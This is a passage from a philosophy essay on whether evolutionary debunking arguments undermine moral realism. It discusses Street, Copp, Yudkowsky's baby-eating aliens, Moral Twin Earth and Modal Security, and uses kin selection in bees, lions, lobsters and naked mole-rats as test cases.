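On this theory, a whole society can be mistaken about morality, because the code people follow may not be the one it would be rational for them to choose. The theory also suggests an answer to Street, and Copp published a reply to her in 2008. Our ancestors depended on cooperation, so selection favoured feelings that helped groups get along. If the true moral claims are the ones in a code that helps groups get along, then selection pushed us roughly towards the truth, even though nobody gained anything by detecting moral facts.

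That link is weak, because selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which may include bullying neighbours or raiding other groups. A code can also help people to cooperate without helping all of them to flourish. Copp's basic idea concerns how members of a society live with one another, so it is less useful for working out how they should treat outsiders. It therefore best explains a match between preferences and moral truth when the preferences concern honesty and fairness within a group.

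In *Morality in a Natural World*, Copp says that his kind of naturalism can explain the authority of moral judgements without compromising moral realism. But Street concluded that his view "is not normative realist in the sense targeted by the Darwinian Dilemma". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, angra mainyu, quotes this conclusion and infers that some kinds of moral realism escape her dilemma. This dispute is partly about how to use the word "realist", but both sides can agree that a society with very different needs might have a different justified code. If killing surplus brothers were the best way for a hive to live together, Copp would have to allow that the bees' code could require it.

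### The aliens who eat their young

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, has imagined aliens who eat their own babies and think they should. He discusses them in a forum thread, *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*. The thread's opening post defines *strong moral realism* as the view that all or almost all beings who understood the world well enough would agree about how it ought to be, and would help to make it that way. The internalist version of the coincidence argument assumes something very similar. According to the post, most philosophers who call themselves realists mean something weaker.

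Yudkowsky thinks these aliens are talking about a different subject from us, though it would be natural to say that they disagree with us about morality. On his view, our word "right" refers to a standard on which babies should live and be happy, while the aliens' word refers to another standard, which he calls "babyeating". A computer that translates their word as "right" therefore mistranslates it. With a better translation, both species would agree about which acts are right and which acts are babyeating. They would also agree that each species finds only its own standard compelling.

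Yudkowsky denies that this is relativism. A relativist would say that if humans wanted to eat babies, it would be right for them to do so, but Yudkowsky says it would still be wrong. When we talk about imaginary people with other values, we still use "right" in our own sense, just as spiders would still have eight legs if everyone started using "eight" to mean seven. He also says that saving a baby is right because children should live and be happy, not because humans approve of it. In his view, human psychology explains only why this moves us.

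Other people in the *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions* thread find this chauvinistic. Countless standards could be called "right", and Yudkowsky seems to have chosen this one because human brains happen to contain it. When they ask why we should do what we prefer and not what the aliens prefer, he answers that children shouldn't die. That answer is sensible if the question is moral, but an alien could defend eating babies in the same way. Neither species could then accuse the other of a mistake, as Street pointed out about naturalists who let our attitudes fix what "good" refers to.

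### Whether the bee makes a mistake

Darwin's imagined sister believes that she has a sacred duty to kill her brothers. Whether she is mistaken depends on which of these views is correct:

| | What fixes the correct values | Whether the bee is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Street | Her own attitudes | Not if her belief survives scrutiny by her other judgements |
| Copp | The code her society would be rational to choose | Not if that code requires the killing |
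| Yudkowsky | The standard that her own word "duty" refers to | Not about "duty" in her sense, though the killing is wrong in ours |

On each view she could be mistaken, for instance in thinking that killing her brothers saves food. On Copp's theory she may also be wrong if her brothers belong to her society and a code that spared them would let everyone live better. But if she makes no error of this kind, she can kill them without having overlooked anything.

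A constructivist can still object to the killing. We care about the brothers' suffering, so we have a reason to stop the sister, and a brother who wants to live has a reason to escape. On Street's view, the sister, her brother and the human onlooker may all act on good reasons while fighting one another. But a constructivist can't say that the sister would stop if she reasoned better. Many people will find this hard to accept, though a realist who rejects internalism can't promise that she would stop either.

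The same problem arises for individual humans. Philosophers often discuss an ideally coherent Caligula, an imaginary version of the Roman emperor whose judgements are consistent and fully informed, and who wants above all to torture people for fun. Nothing else he cares about counts against torture, so by Street's definition the fun of torturing someone is a reason for him to do it.

Street accepts results like this one in a paper about such *ideally coherent eccentrics*. Her main example comes from Parfit. A man cares about his pleasures and pains as anyone does, except that he doesn't care at all about what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain next Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational. Richard Chappell reports in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Street distinguishes two ways to understand the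 man. Chappell argues for a third. On one of Street's readings, the man's preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he bitterly regrets having scheduled an agonising operation. Street points out that he is then effectively at war with himself, with his earlier selves plotting to make his Tuesday self suffer.

If instead he doesn't mind on Tuesday either, it is doubtful that he is in agony, since people in agony want it to stop. In both cases the man is stranger than he first seemed, and Street says roughly the same about all the eccentrics. When we imagine a human being with one odd preference, we feel that he must be making a mistake because a human being with that preference probably would be. A real tyrant usually wants to be loved, resents cruelty to himself, or believes false things about his victims, and he could use any of these to criticise his own cruelty. A Caligula with no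 such attitudes would be more like an alien than a human being.

The reply shows that perfectly coherent torturers would be rare among humans, and it explains some of our resistance to Street's verdict, but it doesn't remove the verdict. It helps less with the bee, because she is already as alien as Street asks us to imagine, and many people still think she shouldn't kill her brothers.

### Moral Twin Earth

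If humans and bees mean different things by "right", they don't disagree when one says that killing brothers is right and the other says that it isn't. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued in the early 1990s that this view gets moral language wrong. They adapted Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet that looks just like Earth, except that the clear liquid its inhabitants call "water" is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. Most philosophers agree that their word doesn't mean what ours does, because it refers to a different substance. A person on Earth who says "water is H₂O" and a person on Twin Earth who says "water is XYZ" are both correct.

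On *Moral* Twin Earth, the moral words differ. Suppose that when we on Earth call acts "right", we are mostly responding to which acts have the best consequences. People on Moral Twin Earth feel more guilt and less sympathy than we do, and they respond instead to whether acts comply with certain strict duties. Both peoples use "right" to decide what to do and to praise and blame one another. Someone from Earth says it is right to kill one innocent person to save five, and someone from Moral Twin Earth says it is not. If "right" worked like "water", both could be correct. But to Horgan and Timmons, and to most people who hear the story, the two seem to disagree about the same question.

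The *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions* thread contains a similar objection that uses human examples. If we can say that the baby-eating aliens are not talking about morality, we could say the same of Spaniards who rank family duty above freedom. We would then have to translate *ética* as "ethics-to-Spaniards", which is absurd. Defenders of slavery could likewise have said that abolitionists were not disagreeing with them, only talking about something else.

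Yudkowsky can answer the example about slavery because he thinks that nearly all humans share one underlying standard, which they understand imperfectly and apply badly. The slaveholder and the abolitionist both refer to that standard, and the slaveholder is wrong about what it requires. This answer depends on the psychological claim that humans share a standard, and another participant in the thread thinks Yudkowsky is more optimistic about that than most relativists are. If people's values would still differ after full reflection, then the two sides in some human moral arguments would also be talking about different subjects.

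He can say that our conflict with the aliens is real but isn't about any fact. Humans might go to war to save the babies even if both sides accepted all the same facts about what is right and what is babyeating. This explains fairly well why the visitor from Moral Twin Earth seems to disagree with us, if the two peoples have to decide together whether to kill the one person. It works less well if they are discussing someone who died a thousand years ago on a third planet, because they still seem to disagree even though they have nothing to decide.

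Someone who accepts Copp's theory can deny that the words differ in meaning. Both peoples could use "wrong" to mean, roughly, what the justified code forbids, just as dogs and humans could share a concept of poison even though different foods are safe for them. They would disagree whenever they made conflicting claims about what the same society's justified code forbids. But if each spoke only about its own society, both could be right, and Horgan and Timmons would say this account leaves out the disagreement we noticed.

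Street's constructivism avoids the problem of two species talking past each other, though with an odd result. Suppose a human tells the bee that she has a reason to spare her brother, and the bee denies it. On Street's definition, they disagree, because both are talking about what reasons the bee has. But if nothing in the bee's standpoint supports sparing him, the bee is correct and the human is mistaken.

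### Giving up a shared standard

All three views reject the first premise of the internalist version of the coincidence argument, that a single moral truth sets the same correct values for every rational mind. They differ over which other parts of internalist moral realism they keep. On Street's view, our reasons come from what we already care about. This explains why discovering them tends to move us, but it also makes them depend on our attitudes. Yudkowsky keeps moral truths that would stay the same if everyone's attitudes changed, but the baby-eating aliens could know all of them and feel no wish to act on them. Similarly, a bee anthropologist could work out exactly which code a human society would be rational to choose without being moved to stop killing her brothers.

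So none of these philosophers expects learning and reasoning to bring humans and bees to the same values. The match they offer between values and moral truth is also not unique to humans, because the bees have one too, and on Street's view so does the ideally coherent Caligula. Michael Smith thinks there are moral reasons only if all fully rational agents would converge, so he would say that creatures who differed this much had no moral reasons.

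On this reply, human preferences can't match a moral truth about what any rational mind should want, because there is no such truth. How much someone gives up by accepting this depends on which view they adopt. Street has to say that the people in Cutter's example, who after full reflection approve of torturing cats for fun, might not be mistaken. Yudkowsky can agree with Cutter that the torture would be wrong, but he has to add that the torturers could know this and be no less rational for continuing.

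## Whether it matters that we could have valued otherwise

Frances Power Cobbe complained that Darwin's theory made our moral sense a "provincial prejudice" of this little world. This worries many realists, even if they think killing brothers is wrong for bees and humans alike. If their ancestors had lived in hives, they might have approved of such killing, and they have to decide whether that should make them less sure it is wrong. The same worry arises about beliefs that come from upbringing, and those cases are easier to judge.

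### When a belief's history should lower our confidence

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen grew up among working-class Marxists in Montreal. *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* (Mogensen 2014) describes how he became less confident of his politics because he thought he would have been much less left-wing if he had grown up in a richer part of the city. Cohen had a similar worry about philosophy. He chose Oxford over Harvard because leaving for Europe seemed more romantic. Like his fellow students at Oxford, he came to believe that some sentences are true purely because of what their words mean, which students at Harvard came to deny. But the fact that he studied at Oxford is no reason to think this belief is correct.

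Mogensen calls this unease *contingency anxiety*. The mere fact that something irrelevant in our past made the difference to what we believe can't be enough to give us reason for doubt. He imagines Albert, who thinks his corner shop closes at midnight. One night Albert eats too much spaghetti, can't sleep, goes for a walk and finds the shop open at one in the morning. If he didn't love spaghetti, he would still have the old belief, but that gives him no reason to doubt what he saw, because his love of spaghetti led him to evidence. Studying at Oxford, by contrast, may have given Cohen an opinion but no better evidence than he would have met at Harvard.

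Luck doesn't seem to be the problem either. In *You just believe that because*, White supposes that Cohen could not have gone to Harvard, perhaps because the United States had blacklisted him for his communist sympathies. Cohen would then have run no real risk of picking up Harvard's opinion, but his worry seems just as serious.

A *defeater* is a reason to give up a belief that one was otherwise entitled to hold. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the belief is false. An *undercutting* defeater casts doubt on the grounds for the belief, as when a scientist learns that someone doctored her data. Darwin's story about the bees doesn't look like evidence that killing one's brother is right, so it seems to count against our moral beliefs only if it undercuts them.

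### Whether we would have noticed a mistake

A belief is *sensitive* if the person would not have held it had it been false. Suppose you think your daughter is a talented pianist, and then learn that parents tend to overrate their children. You would probably have thought her talented even if she were mediocre, so you should be less sure that she is talented. Ruse and Joyce raise the same objection to moral beliefs. They compare two worlds that are alike except that only one contains moral truths, and point out that evolution would give people in both worlds the same moral beliefs.

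But most realists deny that two such worlds are possible, because they think things can't differ morally without also differing in some other way. If the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi was evil, a world where he was not evil is one where he lived differently. Mogensen suggests one where he devoted his life to child literacy. People there would presumably not think him evil, so our belief that he was evil looks sensitive after all.

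Basic moral principles are harder to test. If cruelty is wrong, it is presumably wrong in every possible world, just as 7 is prime in every one. There is then no possible case where cruelty is fine, and so nowhere to check what people would believe if it were. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, any claim about what would happen in an impossible case is trivially true. So our belief that cruelty is wrong, if true, passes the test trivially.

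The bee who believes that she must kill her brothers is in the same position. Her belief is trivially sensitive if her principle is a necessary truth, but not if the principle is false, since she believes it anyway. We would have to know whether she was right before we could tell whether her belief is sensitive, and she would face the same problem in judging ours.

Joyce has suggested that a debunker can ask what we would believe in an *impossible* world where cruelty is fine. Mogensen grants this for the sake of argument, but he finds other problems. One is that we can reasonably hold beliefs that aren't sensitive. If you leave ice in the garden on a hot day, you are justified an hour later in believing that it has melted, though you would believe this even if it somehow hadn't. White thinks that requiring sensitivity would leave us justified in believing hardly anything. If you were a brain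 in a vat, with scientists feeding you a perfect hallucination of ordinary life, you would still believe that you weren't.

Mogensen also doubts that evolution can show what Ruse and Joyce need. He imagines a craftsman who reshapes a spearpoint because he finds the new shape beautiful. The new spear happens to be deadlier, and his people use it to conquer their whole island. Ten generations later, everyone there makes spears in this shape, still because they find it beautiful. An anthropologist who discovered that the design had spread because it killed well would be wrong to conclude that beauty had nothing to do with why people make it. In the same way, a moral belief may have spread because it was useful, even if people held it because they saw that it was true. This supports FitzPatrick's point that biologists haven't ruled out moral insight, although an intelligent bee could defend her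 own moral beliefs in the same way.

### Whether we could easily have been wrong

A belief is *safe* if the person could not easily have believed falsely. Someone who glances at a stopped clock at the one minute when it is right has a true but unsafe belief, because she could easily have looked a minute later and been wrong. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2020) point out in *Modal Security* that even if a claim is necessarily true, it may be one we could easily have denied.

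Clarke-Doane's defence of moral belief relies on the principle that gives their paper its title. Roughly, evidence that undercuts a belief must give us reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive. Clarke-Doane and Baras note that this may follow from the original definition of an undercutting defeater by the philosopher John Pollock, who called it a reason to doubt that you would have had your grounds only if your belief were true. Applied to evolution, the argument runs roughly as follows:

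1. Facts about evolution undercut our basic moral beliefs only if they give us reason to doubt that those beliefs are sensitive or safe.
2. Basic moral truths could not have been false, so facts about evolution give us no reason to doubt that our beliefs in them are sensitive.
3. If evolution was more or less bound to give us these beliefs, we could not easily have believed otherwise, so we have no reason to doubt that they are safe.
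4. So facts about evolution don't undercut these beliefs.

The third step starts from the claim, made by the debunkers Ruse and Joyce, that we would have had our moral beliefs whatever the moral truth was. If evolution would have given us those beliefs in any case, they are very stable, and a stable belief in a necessary truth is safe. To show that our beliefs are unsafe, a debunker has to argue, with Darwin and Street, that we could *easily* have had different ones.

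In one sense we could not have had the bee's values. Many philosophers follow Saul Kripke in thinking that a person's biological origin is essential to them, so nobody who grew from a different egg and sperm could have been you. Mogensen therefore says there is presumably no nearby possibility in which he belongs to a distantly related species. If bees had become intelligent and primates hadn't, there would have been moral beliefs about the hive, but we would not have held them.

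On this view, neither the bee nor the lobster makes our moral beliefs unsafe. A realist who relies on safety should worry much more about smaller differences, such as a different upbringing. A woman who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might think it wrong if a vegetarian family had adopted her as a baby, so her belief about meat may well be unsafe. Her belief that pain is bad is safe, provided it is true, because almost any family would have left her with it. The lobster's beliefs can be safe in the same way, provided they are true, so we can't use safety to determine which species is right.

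But the worry probably doesn't depend on who "we" could have been. The blacklisted Cohen could not have gone to Harvard, yet he still seems to have a problem. If he does, a belief can be safe and still be open to reasonable doubt about its origin.

### The coincidence that remains

Critics of Clarke-Doane press this point, and Cutter's goblins are a useful example for them. Evolution was bound to give the goblins their belief in the Judge, and if the Judge exists, he exists necessarily. So if the goblins are right, their belief is both safe and trivially sensitive. Yet it seems irrational for them to keep it once they know how they got it. Korman and Locke would say it is irrational because the Judge plays no part in explaining why the goblins believe in him.

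A defender of Modal Security can reply that learning how the goblins evolved to believe in the Judge does make it doubtful that their belief is safe. They no longer have any reason to think that he exists, and a false belief isn't safe. But a debunker can say the same about our moral beliefs once we learn where they came from, so this reply saves the principle only by making it useless to the realist. Clarke-Doane writes that the success of debunking arguments depends on whether information can undermine all our beliefs of some kind without giving us a *direct* reason to doubt that they are safe and sensitive. The goblins seem to be a case in which it can.

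Mogensen defends the realist differently, accepting that the match between evolved beliefs and moral truth may be a coincidence. He thinks realists can accept this because people are poor judges of which coincidences need explaining. He compares the match to the physical constants that happen to permit life. Either one is astonishing only if we treat an enormous range of possibilities as equally likely, and it is controversial whether we can sensibly do this, especially if the range is infinite. He argues that if the constants need explaining, we should take the existence of God seriously, and then the moral match is less of a problem too. If the constants don't need explaining, the moral match probably doesn't either.

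But our being alive shows that the constants permit life, and we have no comparable way of confirming that our moral beliefs are true. Someone who already knew their moral beliefs were true could dismiss the coincidence, but the goblins are asking whether to believe in the Judge at all.

### A reason to think we are mistaken

A debunker might claim that we have good reason to think our moral beliefs are *mistaken*, or only that we have no good reason, independent of those beliefs, to think they are *correct*. Vavova argues that neither claim gets the debunker what she wants. The weaker claim is equally true of our senses, as Korman and Locke also point out. White's objection to sensitivity is similar. In both cases the debunker has pointed out that we can't prove we are right, which is true of nearly everything we believe.

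Good reason to think that we are mistaken would be more serious, but a debunker who distrusts all moral beliefs can't use any of them to find such a reason. Disagreement may give her one, because we can tell that two contradictory moral beliefs can't both be true without knowing the moral truth. Sinhababu uses this in *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions* to estimate how reliable our ways of forming moral beliefs are. He measures a process by its *truth ratio*, the proportion of the beliefs it produces that are true. A process that gives different people contradictory moral beliefs has a lower truth ratio as a result, whichever of those beliefs are true.

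Suppose bees and humans form moral beliefs by the same process, and give opposite answers to 40 out of 100 yes-or-no questions. One species is wrong on each disputed question, so at least 40 of their 200 answers are wrong, and the truth ratio is at most 160/200, or 80%. On the disputed questions alone it is 50%, no better than chance.

A realist can deny that the same process is at work. Sinhababu counts beliefs as products of one process if the same kind of causal structure generates them, but he allows its reliability to vary with conditions, as eyesight is good in daylight and bad in the dark. Perhaps moral beliefs are reliable when they evolve in a primate group and unreliable when they evolve in a hive. But we know that darkness impairs eyesight because we have checked, and the realist would need evidence about hives that doesn't assume the bees' moral beliefs are false.

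### Whether an imaginary bee can disagree with us

The intelligent bees are hypothetical, and White finds it hard to see how a hypothetical opponent could threaten anyone's beliefs. Someone could always disagree with us, whether we are right or wrong, so the possibility of disagreement is not evidence either way. Actual disagreement can be evidence, because we should expect more of it if our arguments are bad.

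Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that if learning that our beliefs are contingent gives us reason to revise them, this is because disagreement does. To apply this to beings who don't exist, he adapts an example from David Christensen. You and seventeen friends split a restaurant bill. You work out that each person owes $43, but your friends, who are all experts at mental arithmetic, each get $45. You should doubt your answer. Now suppose you had correctly predicted what they would say and used a mind-changing ray beforehand to make them all say $43. Nobody disagrees with you, but you have no more reason to trust your answer than in the first case.

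It matters whether someone merely *could* disagree with us or *would* disagree if not for something irrelevant to the moral question. Whether primates or bees became intelligent has no bearing on whether it is right to kill one's brother. Mogensen concludes that if we know intelligent bees would think killing their brothers a duty, we should be as troubled as if we had met them.

Their beliefs would also have to conflict with ours. Moruzzi and Volpe's *Interworld Disagreement* discusses alleged disagreements between a person and her counterpart in another possible world. If you think it is raining in Paris and your counterpart thinks it isn't, you may both be right, each about your own world. But you can't both be right when you disagree about a basic moral principle, if such principles are true in every world or in none. So for a realist, the imaginary bee contradicts us.

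Still, we can imagine a creature that disagrees with us about anything, even whether 2 + 2 = 4, and that shouldn't make us doubt everything. Barnett and Li, in *Conciliationism and Merely Possible Disagreement*, try to explain why only some merely possible disagreements matter by proposing a constraint on how the other person's opinion is selected. On a natural application of this idea, a creature we invent *because* it disagrees with us gives us no evidence, but a fair prediction of what some other intelligent species would believe might give us a good deal. Darwin's bee falls somewhere in between, because he based her conscience on what real worker bees do but offered her as an extreme case. A fair sample would also have to include species that would agree with us.

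We also have to decide whether the bee is as good a judge of morality as we are. Your friends at the restaurant are known experts, but we can't check the bee's moral record without relying on our own moral beliefs. Mogensen thinks it helps to know *why* the bee disagrees. You can discount a colleague's opinion about immigration and wages if he holds it only because he hasn't read the latest study. But if you and the bee differ only because you have different ancestors, you can't attribute her opinion to carelessness or missing evidence. White is less convinced that causes matter. He sees no clear reason why a philosopher at Oxford should have worried less if philosophers had disagreed just as much about the question Cohen studied, but without dividing by university.

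Once we have ruled out the discrediting explanations, only the bee's intuition and our own are left. Mogensen argues that someone else's moral intuition gives us some reason to believe what they find intuitive, so a direct clash counts against both sides. Darwin's story would then be some evidence that killing one's brother is right, although it didn't seem to be evidence for this at first. Wedgwood (2010) disagrees in *The moral evil demons*, arguing that what it is rational for you to believe depends on your own mental states, so your intuitions have a role in your thinking that other people's beliefs don't have. This plausibly describes where each of us has to start. It is less clear that we may keep our view after learning that an equally careful thinker finds the opposite obvious, and if we may, the bee may keep its view too.

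If Mogensen is right, imaginary species give us reason to doubt only the beliefs they would reject. His argument doesn't challenge values that all three species would share, such as a hatred of pain, and neither does the internalist version of the coincidence argument. The bee would cast doubt on our belief that brothers have a right to live. The lobster, who sees no more reason to feed her own young than a stranger's, would cast doubt on our belief that we owe more to our own children. But real philosophers, de Lazari-Radek and Singer, already reject that belief and give arguments against it. A parent who has read them and isn't persuaded may not learn much more from imagining the lobster, unless she dismissed their view because she assumed nobody could really find impartiality natural.

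Also, the less sure we are of what the bee and the lobster would think, the less their disagreement should lower our confidence. We can predict what seventeen experts will say about a restaurant bill because the sum has a right answer and they are good at sums. Predicting the moral views of an animal that never developed a conscience is much harder.

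## How different the values of other intelligent species would be

Darwin and Street used animals whose habits would horrify us in human beings to support the premise that evolution would have started other intelligent species with very different basic preferences. Biologists know a good deal about why bees, lions and lobsters treat their relatives as they do, and this knowledge bears on the premise. To rely on Darwin's and Street's examples, we need to know whether the animals really have these dispositions, and whether a species could keep them while becoming intelligent enough to have a conscience.

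### Why worker bees raise their sisters

In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative. The helper pays a cost *c*, in offspring it doesn't have, and the relative gains a benefit *b*, in extra offspring. A gene that inclines animals to help will tend to spread if

*rb* > *c*

where *r* is relatedness, the chance that a gene picked at random from the helper is also in the relative because both inherited it from a recent ancestor. Human full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so selection favours helping a brother when he gains more than twice what the helper loses. We can compare raising a relative's young with raising one's own in a similar way, by counting each young animal in proportion to its relatedness to the helper.

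Bees have unusual families. Fertilised eggs become females and unfertilised eggs become males, so a male has a mother but no father, and he carries one set of genes where a female carries two. Olejarz, Allen and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics*, derive a worker's relatedness to her family from these facts:

- A worker passes half of her genes to each of her offspring, so her relatedness to them is 1/2. (Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs and have sons.)
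- Half of her genes came from her mother, and each of these has an even chance of being in her brother too. The other half came from her father, and her brother has none of those. Her relatedness to him is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4.
- She shares her mother's genes with a sister to the same extent. But a father has only one set of genes to give, so all his daughters get the same ones. If the queen mated with *n* equally successful males, two sisters have the same father with probability 1/*n*, and their average relatedness is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/*n* = 1/4 + 1/(2*n*).

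A worker's relatedness to another worker's son is half her relatedness to that worker, which gives the following figures:

| Fathers in the hive | Sister | Own son | Another worker's son | Brother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

In bees, ants and wasps, a worker whose queen mated with one male spreads more of her genes by raising a sister than by raising her own offspring. But a worker who helps the queen usually raises brothers as well, and with equal numbers of each her average relatedness to them is (3/4 + 1/4)/2 = 1/2, the same as to her own offspring. So she gains by helping only if she can raise more siblings than she could have raised offspring. If the queen mated with ten males, the average falls to 0.275, and the worker has to raise about 1.8 siblings to make up for each offspring she gives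 up. The close relatedness of sisters is therefore not enough to explain why so many of these species have workers that don't breed, although biologists once thought it was.

Honeybee queens mate with many males, yet their workers still help. Olejarz and colleagues argue that sterile workers can evolve easily in such species, because their evolution depends mostly on how much they increase the colony's output. In one example, the queen mates once, the gene for sterility is recessive, and workers originally produced all the males. The gene can begin to spread only if colonies with half their workers sterile reproduce more than 1.2 times as fast as colonies with none. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* responds with genetic models in which, without genetic constraints, having a queen who mates only once always makes altruistic sterility more likely to evolve. On either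 account, worker bees devote themselves to the hive partly because a hive produces far more young than a lone bee could.

### Brothers, cheats and police

Honeybee workers drive their brothers out to die when the mating season ends, because feeding them then brings almost no benefit. Low relatedness doesn't explain this, since a worker whose queen mated with ten males is almost as closely related to a brother as to a sister. *Analysis of Honeybee Drone Activity during the Mating Season in Northwestern Argentina* describes drones as a burden that the colony must feed, and even in the mating season a drone competes with hundreds of males from other colonies. In several species of bumblebee, workers attack males at four or five days old and kill those that don't leave. According to *Single locus complementary sex determination in Hymenoptera*, this stops the males from mating with their sisters.

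An intelligent honeybee might think that a brother who can no longer do anything for the hive has no claim on its food, rather than that killing brothers is a sacred duty in itself. Most people would reject that view too, but they could understand it and argue with it.

Workers also destroy one another's eggs. If the queen has mated with ten males, a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons (0.25) than to another worker's sons (0.15), so she gains if her brothers replace her nephews. But she is most closely related to her own sons, so she would do best if she laid eggs and other bees failed to.

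In *Male Production*, Ratnieks describes how he and Kirk Visscher tested this in honeybees. They used forceps to move eggs laid by queens and by workers into 15 test colonies. Within an hour, many of the workers' eggs had gone while the queens' eggs remained, and all 15 colonies discriminated between the two. Visscher had earlier used a gene for pale body colour to identify workers' sons, and found that they were only about one in a thousand males in hives with a queen.

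Biologists have disputed how much of this behaviour relatedness explains. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, compared 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found no significant link between relatedness and who produces the males. Workers produced under 10% of males in 30 of the 43 species where relatedness should have favoured workers' sons. Hammond and Keller think that workers who lay eggs make the colony less efficient, for instance by neglecting to forage. If so, destroying other workers' eggs could benefit a worker even when all the workers share one father. She would lose a nephew related to her by 0.375, but she would gain overall if the colony could raise more than one and a half brothers in his place.

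A later comparison of 109 species, which Ratnieks also reports, did find a strong link. Of the 41 species in which egg destruction was studied, workers destroyed eggs in all 7 where they were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only 7 of the other 34. This is better evidence that relatedness matters, since it covers twice as many species and allows for their common ancestry. But even where workers were more closely related to other workers' sons, workers' sons made up only 14% of males on average, so efficiency probably matters too.

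Social insect workers seem to have a private interest in cheating by laying their own eggs and a strong interest in stopping other workers from doing the same, whereas Street imagined that creatures like them would care overwhelmingly about the community. Among nine species of wasp and the honeybee, fewer workers try to lay eggs in species where other workers destroy those eggs more reliably. Intelligent bees would probably understand temptation, law enforcement and deterrence, and they might condemn other workers for reproducing while laying eggs of their own.

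The conflict over eggs also complicates a realist reply that De Cruz (2019) considers in *Animal cognition, species invariantism and mathematical realism*. A realist could say that among such creatures nests have rights and individual workers don't, so bee morality differs from ours less than it seems to. That would suit a hive in which every bee wanted the same thing, but workers with conflicting reproductive interests are not much like the cells of one body. A bee who lost her eggs to her sisters might reasonably ask why only the nest has rights.

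### Lions that kill cubs and lobsters that leave their young

Male lions usually take over a pride in small coalitions and hold it for only about two years on average. A lioness whose cubs survive doesn't come into season again until they are at least 18 months old, but if she loses them she starts mating again within days or weeks. New males who kill the cubs therefore father their own about eight months sooner, on average. A newcomer's relatedness to those cubs is usually close to zero, so by Hamilton's rule selection would not favor sparing them, however much they would benefit.

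Street supposed that mothers in a lion-like human species would not hold infanticide against the males, but real lionesses have a lot to lose from it. Africa Geographic reports that the zoologists Craig Packer and Anne Pusey noted several ways females try to prevent it or reduce its effects. For example, lionesses who stay and mate with the new males are more sexually active than usual but have low fertility for the first few months. An intelligent species descended from lions might therefore have no single starting view of infanticide, and its males and females might disagree about it as much as intelligent bees and humans would about killing brothers.

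Other mammals besides lions kill the young of their own species. According to *Strategies, costs and counter‐strategies to sexual coercion*, males commonly do this in species that live in groups with more females than males, where a few males father most of the young but don't stay dominant for long. *Origins of violence* recorded infanticide in 65% of the primate species in its data, and by males in 61%. Chimpanzees also kill infants, though not often. *Intra-community infanticide in wild, eastern chimpanzees* (Lowe, Hobaiter and colleagues, 2019) analysed 24 years of killings and failed attempts within one community in Uganda.

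Male primates often kill infants, yet most humans find such killing appalling, so we can't infer an intelligent species' values from the behaviour of its relatives. But the primate figures also support Street, because her argument doesn't need the example of an intelligent lion if a primate with a slightly different mating system could have developed a conscience that excused killing infants.

Lobsters also differ from us in how they treat their young. According to New York Sea Grant's *Lobster Life Cycle and Habitat*, a female American lobster carries her eggs under her tail for nine or ten months, fans them to give them oxygen and keeps them from fouling. After they hatch, she releases the larvae and does nothing more for them. Animal Diversity Web gives a brood as about 3,000 eggs for a lobster 18 cm long and 75,000 for one of 45 cm, and reports that about one young lobster in a thousand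 survives for four weeks. The Gulf of Maine Research Institute lists other lobsters among the predators that young lobsters hide from.

A lobster has the same relatedness to her offspring, 1/2, as a human mother has to hers, but she can do less to help them. Of 10,000 larvae, about ten will be alive after a month, and currents will have scattered them. An intelligent lobster with a lobster's dispositions might feel strongly about her eggs and nothing about her children, so her ethics of parenthood would end at around hatching, the equivalent of birth, when most human parental duties begin.

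### Naked mole-rats

Wielenberg doubted that we can learn much from Street's example of social insects, because they are so unlike us. Naked mole-rats, which are rodents, weaken this objection. Usually only one female in a colony breeds, with one or a few males, while the other adults dig tunnels, find food and look after her young.

Biologists call animals *eusocial* if some of them give up much or all of their reproduction to raise the offspring of others. Olejarz and colleagues list naked mole-rats among the main examples, with ants, bees, wasps and termites. They say eusociality has evolved some 10 to 20 times, about half of them in species where both sexes have two sets of genes, as humans do. De Cruz gives a lower count, of three to eleven, across insects, shrimps and mammals. On either count, eusociality can evolve without the genetics of bees. Full siblings in an ordinary mammal family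 have a relatedness of 1/2, the same as parent and child, so a young mammal that stays home to help can spread its genes if it raises more siblings than it could have raised offspring.

Mole-rats nurse their young, as all mammals do, and can live for more than thirty years, so a hive-like society can exist in animals with much of our basic biology. Intelligent mole-rats might still not share the conscience of the sisters in Darwin's example, because both males and females work in a mole-rat colony and there is no class of idle brothers to expel. They would be more likely to think that most members of their colony have a duty not to have children.

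### Whether intelligence requires a certain way of life

A species has to become highly intelligent before it can have moral views, and perhaps only some kinds of animal can. A common argument runs roughly like this:

1. Large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to grow and to learn.
2. So highly intelligent animals will tend to have a long childhood, during which adults feed and protect them.
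3. Most of what a highly intelligent animal knows comes from others, so it has to live with others peacefully enough to learn from them.
4. Animals that live together and cooperate also benefit from intelligence, because they have to keep track of allies, rivals and cheats.
5. So highly intelligent species will tend to care for their young, limit violence within the group and mind who cooperates.

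Simon Fitzpatrick (not the William FitzPatrick who defends moral reasoning) similarly writes in *Animal Morality* that many evolutionary theorists think morality itself spread because it made cooperation easier. Marc Bekoff and Jessica Pierce argue that some animals have morality, and they think wolves, dolphins and other social animals needed it for the same reason.

If the argument works, lobsters as they are now won't develop moral philosophy. Their descendants would first have to live together and raise their young, and by then they would probably care about children. Bees and mole-rats are harder to rule out, since they cooperate more than almost any other animals.

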